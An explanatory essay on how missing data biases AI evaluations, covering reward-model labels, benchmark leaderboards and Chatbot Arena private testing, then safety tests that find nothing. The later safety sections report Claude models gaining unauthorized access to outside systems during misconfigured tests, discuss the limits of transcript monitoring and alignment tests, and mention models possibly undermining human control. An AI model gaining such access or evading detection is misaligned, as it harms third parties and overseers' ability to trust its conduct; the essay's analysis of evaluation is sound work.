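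Missing ratings can also affect the result when developers turn ratings into preferences. Suppose answer A gets 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty on a scale from 1 to 5, and answer B gets 4 for helpfulness and has no honesty rating. Averaging only the available ratings gives 3.5 for A and 4 for B, so B wins partly because nobody rated its honesty. With an honesty rating, B's average could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5. Since that range includes A's 3.5, the ratings don't determine which answer is better, and the developer should leave the pair out or get the missing rating.

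### Steps after the first error

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Labelling every step is slow, so labellers often stop at the first mistake, as they did for PRM800K, OpenAI's 2023 dataset of mathematics solutions. If the fourth of ten steps is wrong, the last six have no label.

Suppose 100 solutions have ten steps each. Forty are entirely correct, and the other sixty go wrong at step 4. Labellers mark 580 steps as correct and 60 as wrong, and leave 360 unlabelled.

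Filling the 360 missing labels with "wrong" could mislabel useful steps that follow a mistake. A later step may be valid algebra applied to a wrong number, and some models notice their own errors and correct them. This rule would penalize the correction as much as the error. It would also make 60% of all labels for steps 5 to 10 "wrong", which could train the reward model to give late steps low scores in general. Filling the gaps with "correct" would reward steps that build on a false result.

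Masking avoids made-up labels but leaves a biased sample. Every labelled step after step 4 comes from a solution without errors, so all 240 of those labels are "correct". A reward model trained on this sample could learn to rate every late step as correct.

In Rubin's terms, these labels are missing at random, because whether a step has a label depends only on the recorded labels before it. But reweighting can't correct the sample, since no step after an error has a label.

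Whether this matters depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Suppose the model gives the fourth step, which is wrong, a score of 0.1 and each of the other nine steps a score of 0.95.

| Rule | Score for the solution |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.06 |

Masking works well when the step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, because one clear error is enough to give the solution a low score, and unreliable scores for later steps can't raise it. With the average, the unsupported scores for steps 5 to 10 make up most of the total and outweigh the low score for the mistake.

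The minimum and the product also give a low score to a solution that contains an error and then corrects it. To reward such corrections, a reward model needs labels for steps after the first mistake. Labelling all 360 missing steps may cost too much, but labellers could label every step in a random tenth of the faulty solutions. In the example, that would add 36 labels.

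## Leaderboards with empty cells

A leaderboard combines scores from many benchmarks into one ranking, but few models have a score on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) collected results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its table held 1,324 of a possible 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty, even though the paper excluded every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

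A cell may be empty because the benchmark went out of use before the model appeared, because nobody paid for the run, or because the developer ran the test and withheld a result it disliked. The table looks the same in each case, and the rule for handling empty cells can change which model ranks first.

### Two models and one missing score

Suppose model A scores 90 and 60 on two tests, for an average of 75. Model B scores 90 on the first test and has no score on the second, where the median score is 65.

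| Rule for the empty cell | Value B gets on the second test | B's total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | 0 | 45 | A |
| Average only the reported scores | 90, in effect | 90 | B |
| Fill with the median | 65 | 77.5 | B |
| Fill with an equal blend of the median and B's own average | 77.5 | 83.75 | B |
| Compare on shared tests only | None | 90 against A's 90 | Tie |

The worst-case bounds for B are 45 and 95, and B is ahead if it would have scored above 60 on the second test. The two models tie on the only test they share, so their ranking depends entirely on the rule for handling the missing score.

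Leaderboards that give their tests different weights often handle gaps by reweighting, or dividing a model's weighted sum of scores by the total weight of the tests it reported. This generalizes the second rule in the table, and it ignores how hard each test is. Suppose the median is 88 on the first test and 65 on the second, and a third model takes only the second test and scores 80. That model is 15 points above its test's median, while B's 90 on the first test is only 2 points above, but B ranks higher because it took the easier test.

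The rules also give developers different incentives. If A's developer withheld the 60, A would have the same scores as B. Its total would rise from 75 to 77.5 with median filling, 83.75 with blending and 90 with reported scores only. In general, withholding a score raises a model's total whenever the score is lower than the value the program would fill in. The best argument for zero filling is that it never rewards withholding, because no score on these tests can be below 0. Its drawback is that it lowers a model's total just as much when the developer couldn't have prevented the gap.

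Comparing models only on the tests they share avoids inventing data, but it works less well with many models than with two. If each pair among three models shares a different test, A can beat B on the first, B can beat C on the second and C can beat A on the third, which gives no ranking. Using only tests that every model has taken may leave no tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, found that no benchmark had scores for every model in its data.

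### Zeros on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023 a user of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard complained that its averages counted empty columns as 0. The defence was that this stopped partly tested models from leading the table, which it does. With four tests, a model that averages 70 on three and has no result on the fourth gets 52.5 instead of 70.

But the defence is weaker here than for a leaderboard that collects developers' own figures. Hugging Face ran the tests itself, so a missing score usually meant an unfinished or failed job, and developers had no bad score to hide. Leaving models unranked until their tests were complete would have stopped partly tested models from leading without giving them a false average.

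*Set to 0 if metric not found* (Xenova, 2023) changed one line of the leaderboard's code so that a missing metric was recorded as 0. Xenova, who worked at Hugging Face, left the description blank. A colleague accepted the change the same day, and the zeros stayed on the leaderboard.

According to a later bug report, sieu-n's *Nan is not captured properly*, the code looked for missing results by checking for `None`, but they were stored as NaN. The check therefore missed about 40 of 2,000 models, whose averages also became NaN. sieu-n's correction would have divided the sum of each model's successful scores by four, which counts the missing score as 0. The NaN was arguably better for readers, because it showed that a result was missing. A maintainer asked for an example of an affected model and later closed the report for inactivity.

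### BenchLM's filled scores

In July 2026, BenchLM, a website that ranks language models, described faults in its own method for filling in missing scores. The site has an interest in presenting its repairs well, though the faults it admitted reflect badly on it. It had ranked Qwen3.7 Max below Qwen3.7 Plus, although Max outperformed Plus on 27 of the 32 tests with results for both.

Filling gaps can easily cause a reversal like this. Suppose one model averages 72 on 32 shared tests and another averages 70. The first has also taken eight hard tests, where it averages 40, which is the median. The second skipped them, and the program fills its gaps with 55, an equal blend of 40 and 70. The totals are then

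- first model: (32 × 72 + 8 × 40)/40 = 65.6
- second model: (32 × 70 + 8 × 55)/40 = 67.0

The better model ranks lower because it took the hard tests. A count of wins alone doesn't show which model is better, since a model could win 27 tests by one point each, lose five by six points each, and trail on average. But 27 wins out of 32 should at least prompt the people who run the site to check its formula.

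BenchLM also reported that refilling the gaps changed 170 of 272 scores. Filled values depend on other models' results, so new results for some models can change the scores of others. In the two-model example, if new entrants raise the median on the second test from 65 to 69, B's total rises from 77.5 to 79.5 without B being retested. A reader who compares last week's ranking with this week's could mistake that rise for an improvement in B.

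Ten days later BenchLM replaced the method with one that widens a model's uncertainty where results are missing. Under such a rule, a model with few scores can still appear near the top, but its wide interval shows how little evidence supports the position. The drawback is that many neighbouring models become impossible to separate, and a ranking site may struggle to persuade its readers to accept that.

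### Ranking from partial orders

Some statistical methods avoid filling in scores and work with rankings instead. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, proposed one for language-processing benchmarks. It has four steps:

1. For each test, rank the systems that have a score.
2. Consider every complete ranking that keeps those systems in the same order, with the untested systems inserted anywhere.
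3. For each pair of systems, calculate the share of these complete rankings in which the first is above the second.
4. Add up the shares over all tests and rank the systems by their totals.

The last step is a Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Listing all the complete rankings would take far too long with many systems, but the shares have a simple form. If k systems have scores on a test, an untested system is equally likely to land in any of the k + 1 positions around them. It therefore beats the system in place r with probability

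r / (k + 1)

Two untested systems each beat the other with probability 1/2.

Systems P, Q and R all have scores on test 1 and rank in that order. Test 2 has scores only for P and Q, and P ranks higher. Test 3 has scores only for Q and R, and Q ranks higher.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1.67 | 1 | 4.67 |
| Q | 1 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

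The final order is P, Q, R. But R earns a full point for missing test 2 and only a third of a point for taking test 3 and losing. A system that misses a test always earns the average number of points, so the method resembles median filling. A developer still gains by skipping any test on which its model would finish in the lower half.

Himmi and colleagues took the scores of ten systems on four types of task from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, and removed 18 of the 40 scores.

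| System | Scores left | Place by plain average | Place by Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| M7 | One, 92.6 on sentence retrieval | 1st | 5th |
| M0 | Three, averaging 86.8 | 3rd | 1st |
| M5 | None | Last | 6th |
| M9 | Three, averaging 83.9 | 5th | Last |

The plain average puts M7 first because M7's only score comes from a task with high scores, although M0 scored higher on that task. The Borda count corrects this, but it also puts M5, which has no scores, in sixth place, above M9 and several other systems that have them. M9 did badly on all three of its tasks, so its low place is fair. M5's place only reflects the assumption that an unknown system is average, and a leaderboard should leave such a system unranked.

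To compare the methods more broadly, the researchers removed scores at random from real benchmark tables and measured how well the new rankings matched the complete ones. Their method's correlation with the complete ranking was more than 10 points higher than that of plain averaging, especially when 5% to 40% of the scores were missing. The two methods chose the same winner in only 10% to 52% of trials, depending on the benchmark. These are good results for gaps that arise by chance, but the experiment didn't test gaps that developers create by withholding bad scores.

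The method's assumption is stronger than Rubin's missing completely at random. Even if chance alone had emptied the cells, a system that wins every other test would probably not finish in the middle of this one. The method never uses a system's results on one test to place it on another. But it also makes no assumption about scales, so it can combine accuracy with speed or error counts. Multiplying all the scores on one test by ten changes a plain average but not the Borda count.

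Himmi and colleagues also derive a margin of error for the share of comparisons that one system wins against another. With z comparisons and an error rate δ, it is

c = √(−log δ / 2z)

For BenchLM's two Qwen models, z = 32 and the observed share is 27/32 = 84%. With δ = 0.05 the margin is 22 points, so the lower limit is about 63%, which is above half. The formula assumes the tests are independent, but benchmarks that measure similar skills are not, so the true margin is wider. Even a system that wins every shared test needs at least six of them for its lower limit to be above half.

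### Estimating one ability from scattered scores

A latent-ability model makes fuller use of the table. It assumes that each AI model has a single hidden capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and estimates both from whatever scores exist. Schools have long used similar methods, under the name item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exams. In the version by Ho and colleagues, a model with capability C should get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

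score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The fitting works as follows:

1. The program sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. It adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Only cells with scores count, and a small penalty discourages extreme values.
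3. It fixes the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. Without this step, the zero point would be arbitrary, as it is for a reward model.

If both slopes in the two-model table are 1 and there is no penalty, the formula puts A's capability 2.2 units above the first test's difficulty, based on its 90% score. B also scored 90% on that test, so it has the same capability. A's 60% on the second test puts that test's difficulty 0.4 units below A's capability, so B's predicted score there is also 60%. The models tie, as they do on shared tests, but this method can also compare models that have no test in common, as long as other models' scores connect their tests.

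The method fits only the reported scores, but it assumes that the missing ones would have followed the same curve. Skipping a test only because it is too hard for the model does not bias the estimate of the model's general capability. The estimate becomes too high if the developer skips tests on which the model does worse than that capability would predict.

Real models have uneven skills of this kind. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Suppose a model has a general capability of 2.0 but performs on coding tests like a model at 2.3. If its developer publishes only coding scores, the index will put it at 2.3. The leading models in the study improved by about 0.55 units a year, so this 0.3-unit overestimate equals more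 than six months of progress.

The single number predicts published scores well, explaining 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. But this doesn't show that the method would predict the withheld scores.

The number of benchmarks can also distort the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though no model has answered a new question. And the newest benchmarks have few scores from models that do well on them, which probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

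Epoch AI uses this approach for its continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to these. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance from different amounts of reasoning effort, Epoch takes the highest. This makes sense if the index is meant to measure a model's best performance, but it favours models that have been tested more often. If a model's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 2.3 points above its typical score, while a single run has no such upward bias.

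*The Price of Intelligence* fits a similar model and then corrects for thin evidence. It moves each estimate towards the typical capability of models that entered the market in the same period, and moves the least precise estimates most. The usual formula for this is

adjusted estimate = μ + (estimate − μ) · τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average for the group, τ is how widely true capabilities vary around it, and s is the standard error of the model's estimate. With μ = 1, τ = 0.5 and an estimate of 2, the adjusted estimate is 1.96 for a well-tested model with s = 0.1 and 1.5 for a barely tested one with s = 0.5.

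This is also a default, since it assumes that a model with almost no data is ordinary for its time. But the default loses influence as evidence accumulates, whereas median filling fills gaps the same way for a model with 30 scores as for one with two. Until more results arrive, the default will still underrate an exceptional new model and overrate a weak model with few tests.

### Missing comparisons on Chatbot Arena

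Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids much of the problem by collecting comparisons instead of benchmark scores. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Because both models answer the same prompt, neither can benefit from an easier test. The empty cells are pairs of models that no visitor has compared.

At first the site used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

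E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each vote, a model's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and E is the score expected from the two models' current ratings. A new model usually starts at 1000. Suppose its true strength is 1200, it meets opponents rated 1200, and K is 4. On average, its rating will be about 1083 after 100 votes and 1188 after 500. The arbitrary starting value matters less as votes accumulate, but it still strongly affects the rating of a model with few votes.

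LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most reward models. This method fits all the votes at once and ignores their order, so the result doesn't depend on a starting value. Models with fewer votes get wider intervals. Arena's published ratings still include 1000, but only because the site multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1000 to make them look like chess ratings, a step Arena calls "purely cosmetic".

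The default is still used elsewhere. *WB-Elo Computation* describes a rating for WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, that starts from a model's Arena rating if it has one and from 1000 if it doesn't. It then updates the ratings with simulated contests based on WildBench scores. All 16 models that LMSYS listed in its 2023 announcement had ratings between 1016 and 1217, so a model new to Arena would start below every one of them.

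The Bradley–Terry model uses common opponents to estimate results for pairs that have never met. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 points above C, the model predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), this requires that strength carry over from one opponent to the next, that chains of contests connect all the competitors, and that the recorded contests be a fair sample.

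Retiring models makes these conditions harder to meet, because an old model's rating then depends on old opponents and old prompts. In 2023 LMSYS noticed that the March version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1201, while the June version that had replaced it had only 1152. One possible reason was that the March version had never been compared with the newer models. LMSYS could check this because the March version was still available. It brought the model back, collected 1,000 new votes and found that the model still did well.

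Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving contests, although the official list of retired models had only 47. The site has since promised to publish a list of all retirements. Arena also shows some models more often than others, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes how its ranking code reweights the votes to treat models with fewer contests fairly. Reweighting can correct for this because the site knows how often it showed each model (in Rubin's terms, those comparisons are missing at random), but it can't recover a score that the site never publishes.

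### Unpublished variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 such models on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. If a developer releases only the model with the best score, the public leaderboard doesn't show the others.

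As in best-of-n sampling, the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, and the error grows with the noise. For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the rating's standard error is about 6.3 points. The highest estimate among 50 identical variants should then exceed their true rating by about 14 points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning only 52% of votes, but it can move a model up several places when ratings are close.

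Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures don't agree with each other. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. In their small real experiment, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on Arena.

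LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and so has an interest in the dispute, contested the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points above, and adds that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this width determined the result. According to the paper, the simulation instead generated contests and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them.

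The operators also pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap, and they are right that a 17-point gap is ordinary noise when the ratings have margins of about 20 points. But a developer can gain four places from that noise by submitting the same model twice. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

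The technical note separates luck from real differences between variants and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 6.3. The winner's estimated rating will be about 42 points above the group's average. Roughly 38 of those points are real and would remain if new votes were collected, while the other 4 are luck.

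LMArena makes a strong case for the narrow point that a released model's rating soon becomes accurate. But the real part of the gain reflects what Arena's voters like, and a developer who tests 27 variants can fit a model to their taste far better than a rival who tests one. The winner may not have the same advantage in other uses. Publishing the 26 missing ratings would also show how typical the winner was of the developer's work. The software developer Simon Willison criticized an early reply from the site for not addressing the unpublished scores.

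LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit several variants if there was capacity. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories between January and March 2025, but that alone doesn't show whether LMArena turned any away.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to a fixed number of tests at once, such as three. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating has settled. If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes remove the part of the winner's rating that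 came from luck, but the public table still has no entries for the losing variants.

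## Safety tests that find nothing

People can read too much into a test even when it has no missing scores. Suppose a developer gives an AI model 100 chances to do something dangerous, such as deleting a company's backups, and it never does. The 0 is a real measurement, provided that the runs didn't produce blank output, which would also be scored as harmless. But "the risk is low" is a claim about millions of later runs that nobody has tested. Whether the result supports that claim depends on the number of runs, how closely they resemble real use, and whether the test would have caught the behaviour.

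### Zero events in n runs

If a model misbehaves in a share r of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

Finding 0 incidents in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of 3%. The rate may well be far lower, or 0, but 100 runs are too few to show that. In a product with a million conversations a day, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 incidents daily. Even 10,000 clean runs would be compatible with 300 incidents a day. A test of realistic size can rule out common faults, but clean runs alone can never show that a system is safe enough if a single incident could be a catastrophe.

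The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 100 runs are ten prompts run ten times each, and the prompt alone determines whether the model misbehaves, the test has only ten independent trials and the limit is 26%.

### Cases that the test would miss

A test may also overlook misbehaviour that did occur, for instance because an AI judge misread the record. If it detects a share d of real cases, the rate of detected cases is r · d, and the limit becomes

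r ≈ 3/(n · d)

| Share of cases detected (d) | Limit after 100 clean runs | Limit after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 0% | None | None |

With d = 0.3, a developer needs about 333 clean runs to reach the limit that 100 would give with a perfect detector.

Developers can estimate d by planting known cases among the records and counting how many the test finds. If it finds 6 of 20, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. The limit after 100 clean runs could then be from 5.5% to 25%. Planted cases may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimate of d too high.

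Even a rough value of d is hard to get for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

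Known misses help show how far to trust a safety test that finds nothing. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because they had missed some mild misbehaviour, and it suspected that similar behaviour remained undiscovered. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible, but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use in which no major incidents occurred.

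Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's own records for misbehaviour. During some cybersecurity tests, a configuration error had connected Claude models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. But the search that collected the transcripts had missed some in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August 2026 while preparing records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The first scan could not have found it, however well it detected incidents in the transcripts it did read.

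Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A method that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. If four more incidents existed, a scan with that detection rate would have an 8% chance of missing them all. The four known incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the scan may be worse at finding other kinds.

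Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage set aside wouldn't help much. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the upper limit on the rate of missed cases would be 0.1%, or about 470,000 of the remaining 472 million transcripts. For events this rare, planting known cases is a far more practical check.

Safeguards in daily use can have the same weakness. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, describes a gap that the company missed for eleven months in its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful requests and replies. A lack of alarms is no evidence about traffic that a classifier doesn't cover.

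### How much a clean test should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous after a test finds nothing. Write q for the probability before the test and w for the test's power, the chance that it would find something if the model were dangerous. If the test never raises a false alarm,

probability after a clean test = q(1 − w) / (q(1 − w) + 1 − q)

When w = 0, this equals q, so the test has changed nothing. When w = 1, it equals 0.

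The power depends on how often a dangerous model would misbehave. If it did so in a share r of runs,

w = 1 − (1 − r · d)ⁿ

Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 1% of runs, and the developer starts with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Runs | Share of cases detected | Power of the test | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 8% |
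| 1,000 | 30% | 95% | 1.2% |

A developer could describe each of these results as "no dangerous behaviour found", but the first is very weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, while the last is strong evidence.

If a model in public use could do a whole field's research by itself, some of its many users would probably notice and talk about it. Months without such reports are therefore good evidence that it can't. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence against secret misuse, because the people responsible have reason to hide it.

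### Capability tests with weak prompting or tools

Some safety tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous. If the model fails the task, that can mean it lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out an ability, which includes choosing the prompt, tools and time limit, and sometimes training the model further.

The difference can be large, as with the 20-point gap between harnesses that Buchanan and colleagues closed with longer time limits. Extra time shouldn't lower the score in the faster harness, so the original limits had hidden at least 20 points of GPT 5.4's ability in the slower one. Terminal-Bench doesn't measure danger, but time limits can also hide ability in a test that does. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves 50% of a set of hazardous tasks, and the model scores 35%. If the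 test hid 20 points, the model's real ability would be 55%, which is above the threshold.

A safety test can also easily miss an ability if it makes too few attempts. A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Someone who can recognize a success and is willing to try 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one.

Because a test can understate a model's abilities, testers can choose to act at a score below the level that worries them. If 50% would worry them and they think better elicitation could add 20 points, they can act at 30%. But they have to guess how much better elicitation could add, and that amount can grow after release as users build better tools. A capability test that found nothing worrying therefore becomes weaker evidence of safety over time, even though the model hasn't changed.

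A developer may also know how to get more out of its model than an outside evaluator does. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. Such a checklist helps only to the extent that the developer's answers are accurate and complete.

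### A missing answer reported as "no"

Capability tests can no longer help rule out danger once models pass them. By February 2026, Claude models had passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of them believed the model could.

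METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this wasn't accurate, because five of the 16 had first chosen something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no". METR proposed saying instead that one person did not answer directly and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

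With one answer missing, the share of participants who thought the model met the threshold was between 0% and 6%. METR didn't think the error changed the overall conclusion. It expected Anthropic to correct the wording, and it dropped the point from an updated version of its review.

One of METR's more important objections was that the lowest option on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance of automation at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. METR recommended offering an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

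The follow-up could also lower the count of worrying answers but not raise it, because the five people who gave such answers were asked to reconsider, while nobody asked the other eleven whether they had been too confident. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, found no sign of strong pressure in them, and called this a minor issue. It was more doubtful that staff could judge how much more a model they had hardly used might do with better elicitation.

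METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based this judgment on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report.

### When a test can't settle the question

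When the evidence is unclear, developers still have to decide whether to treat the model as below the danger threshold until a test shows otherwise, or as possibly above it until the evidence rules that out.

Anthropic followed the second in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are protections that get stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 crossed this line. But the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic therefore couldn't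 rule out the need for ASL-3 and applied it as a precaution. It said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the weaker protections were enough.

As part of the precaution, classifiers checked the model's inputs and outputs in real time. This took a moderate amount of extra computing, and the classifiers inevitably blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic expected the blocking to affect only a narrow range of traffic and set up exemptions for organisations it had vetted. It also tightened its security against theft of the model. The precaution let the company practise using protections it expected to need soon anyway.

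The table shows when the precaution is worthwhile, assuming the safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if the model were above the threshold. It uses the probabilities from the weakest and strongest tests above.

| Probability that the model is above the threshold | Expected harm if treated as below | Cost if treated as possibly above |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 3.1 | 1 |
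| 1.2% | 0.2 | 1 |

If the harm would be 20 times as large as the cost of the safeguards, they are worth using when the probability of harm exceeds 5%. If it would be 1,000 times as large, the break-even probability is 0.1%, and even the stronger test doesn't justify skipping them. If the safeguards prevent only half of the harm, the break-even probability doubles. Anthropic wrote that its first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

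The two conventions also give developers different incentives for testing. If a model counts as below the threshold until someone proves otherwise, a developer saves money by testing badly, much as a developer can gain on some leaderboards by leaving a poor score unpublished. If the model is instead treated as possibly above the threshold, a developer who tests badly keeps paying for safeguards that a better test can show to be unnecessary.

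But no finite test can prove that a danger is absent, so the cautious convention would require every safeguard for every model forever unless it included a stated standard for ruling dangers out. Anthropic did not apply the convention that strictly, and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because the model's results, though better than its predecessor's, were not close to the threshold.

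Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 on Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had never publicly defined ASL-4, though it promised in 2023 to do so before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision changed how the levels worked. That may answer the charge of a broken promise, but without a public definition of ASL-4, outsiders still can't judge whether a test was strong enough to rule it out.

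### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what the developers intend, as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in part, that undiscovered severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour pervasively is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training methods that Anthropic actually used, and its alignment tests. Each claim is only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

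Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence of safety, but only if they don't all miss the same kinds of problem. Suppose each of four tests has a 50% chance of finding a real problem. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and four clean results reduce a 20% probability of danger to 1.5%. If they all miss the same kinds of problem, the chance that all four miss it is still 50%, and four clean results reduce the probability of danger only to 11%. As with ensembles of reward models, agreement among the tests doesn't show whether they are independent.

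Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would probably have produced the same rating for more dangerous models, the rating is weak evidence that these models are safe.

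METR could still agree with the rating because a catastrophe requires a model that is both willing and able to cause one:

risk ≤ probability that the model is able to cause the harm

If that probability is 1%, the risk is at most 1%, even if the alignment tests are worthless. If it rises to 50% in a later model, the risk could be as high as 50%, and the developer needs good evidence about the model's intentions or its safeguards. So the reason METR gave for agreeing will get weaker as models improve.

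Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change METR's conclusions.

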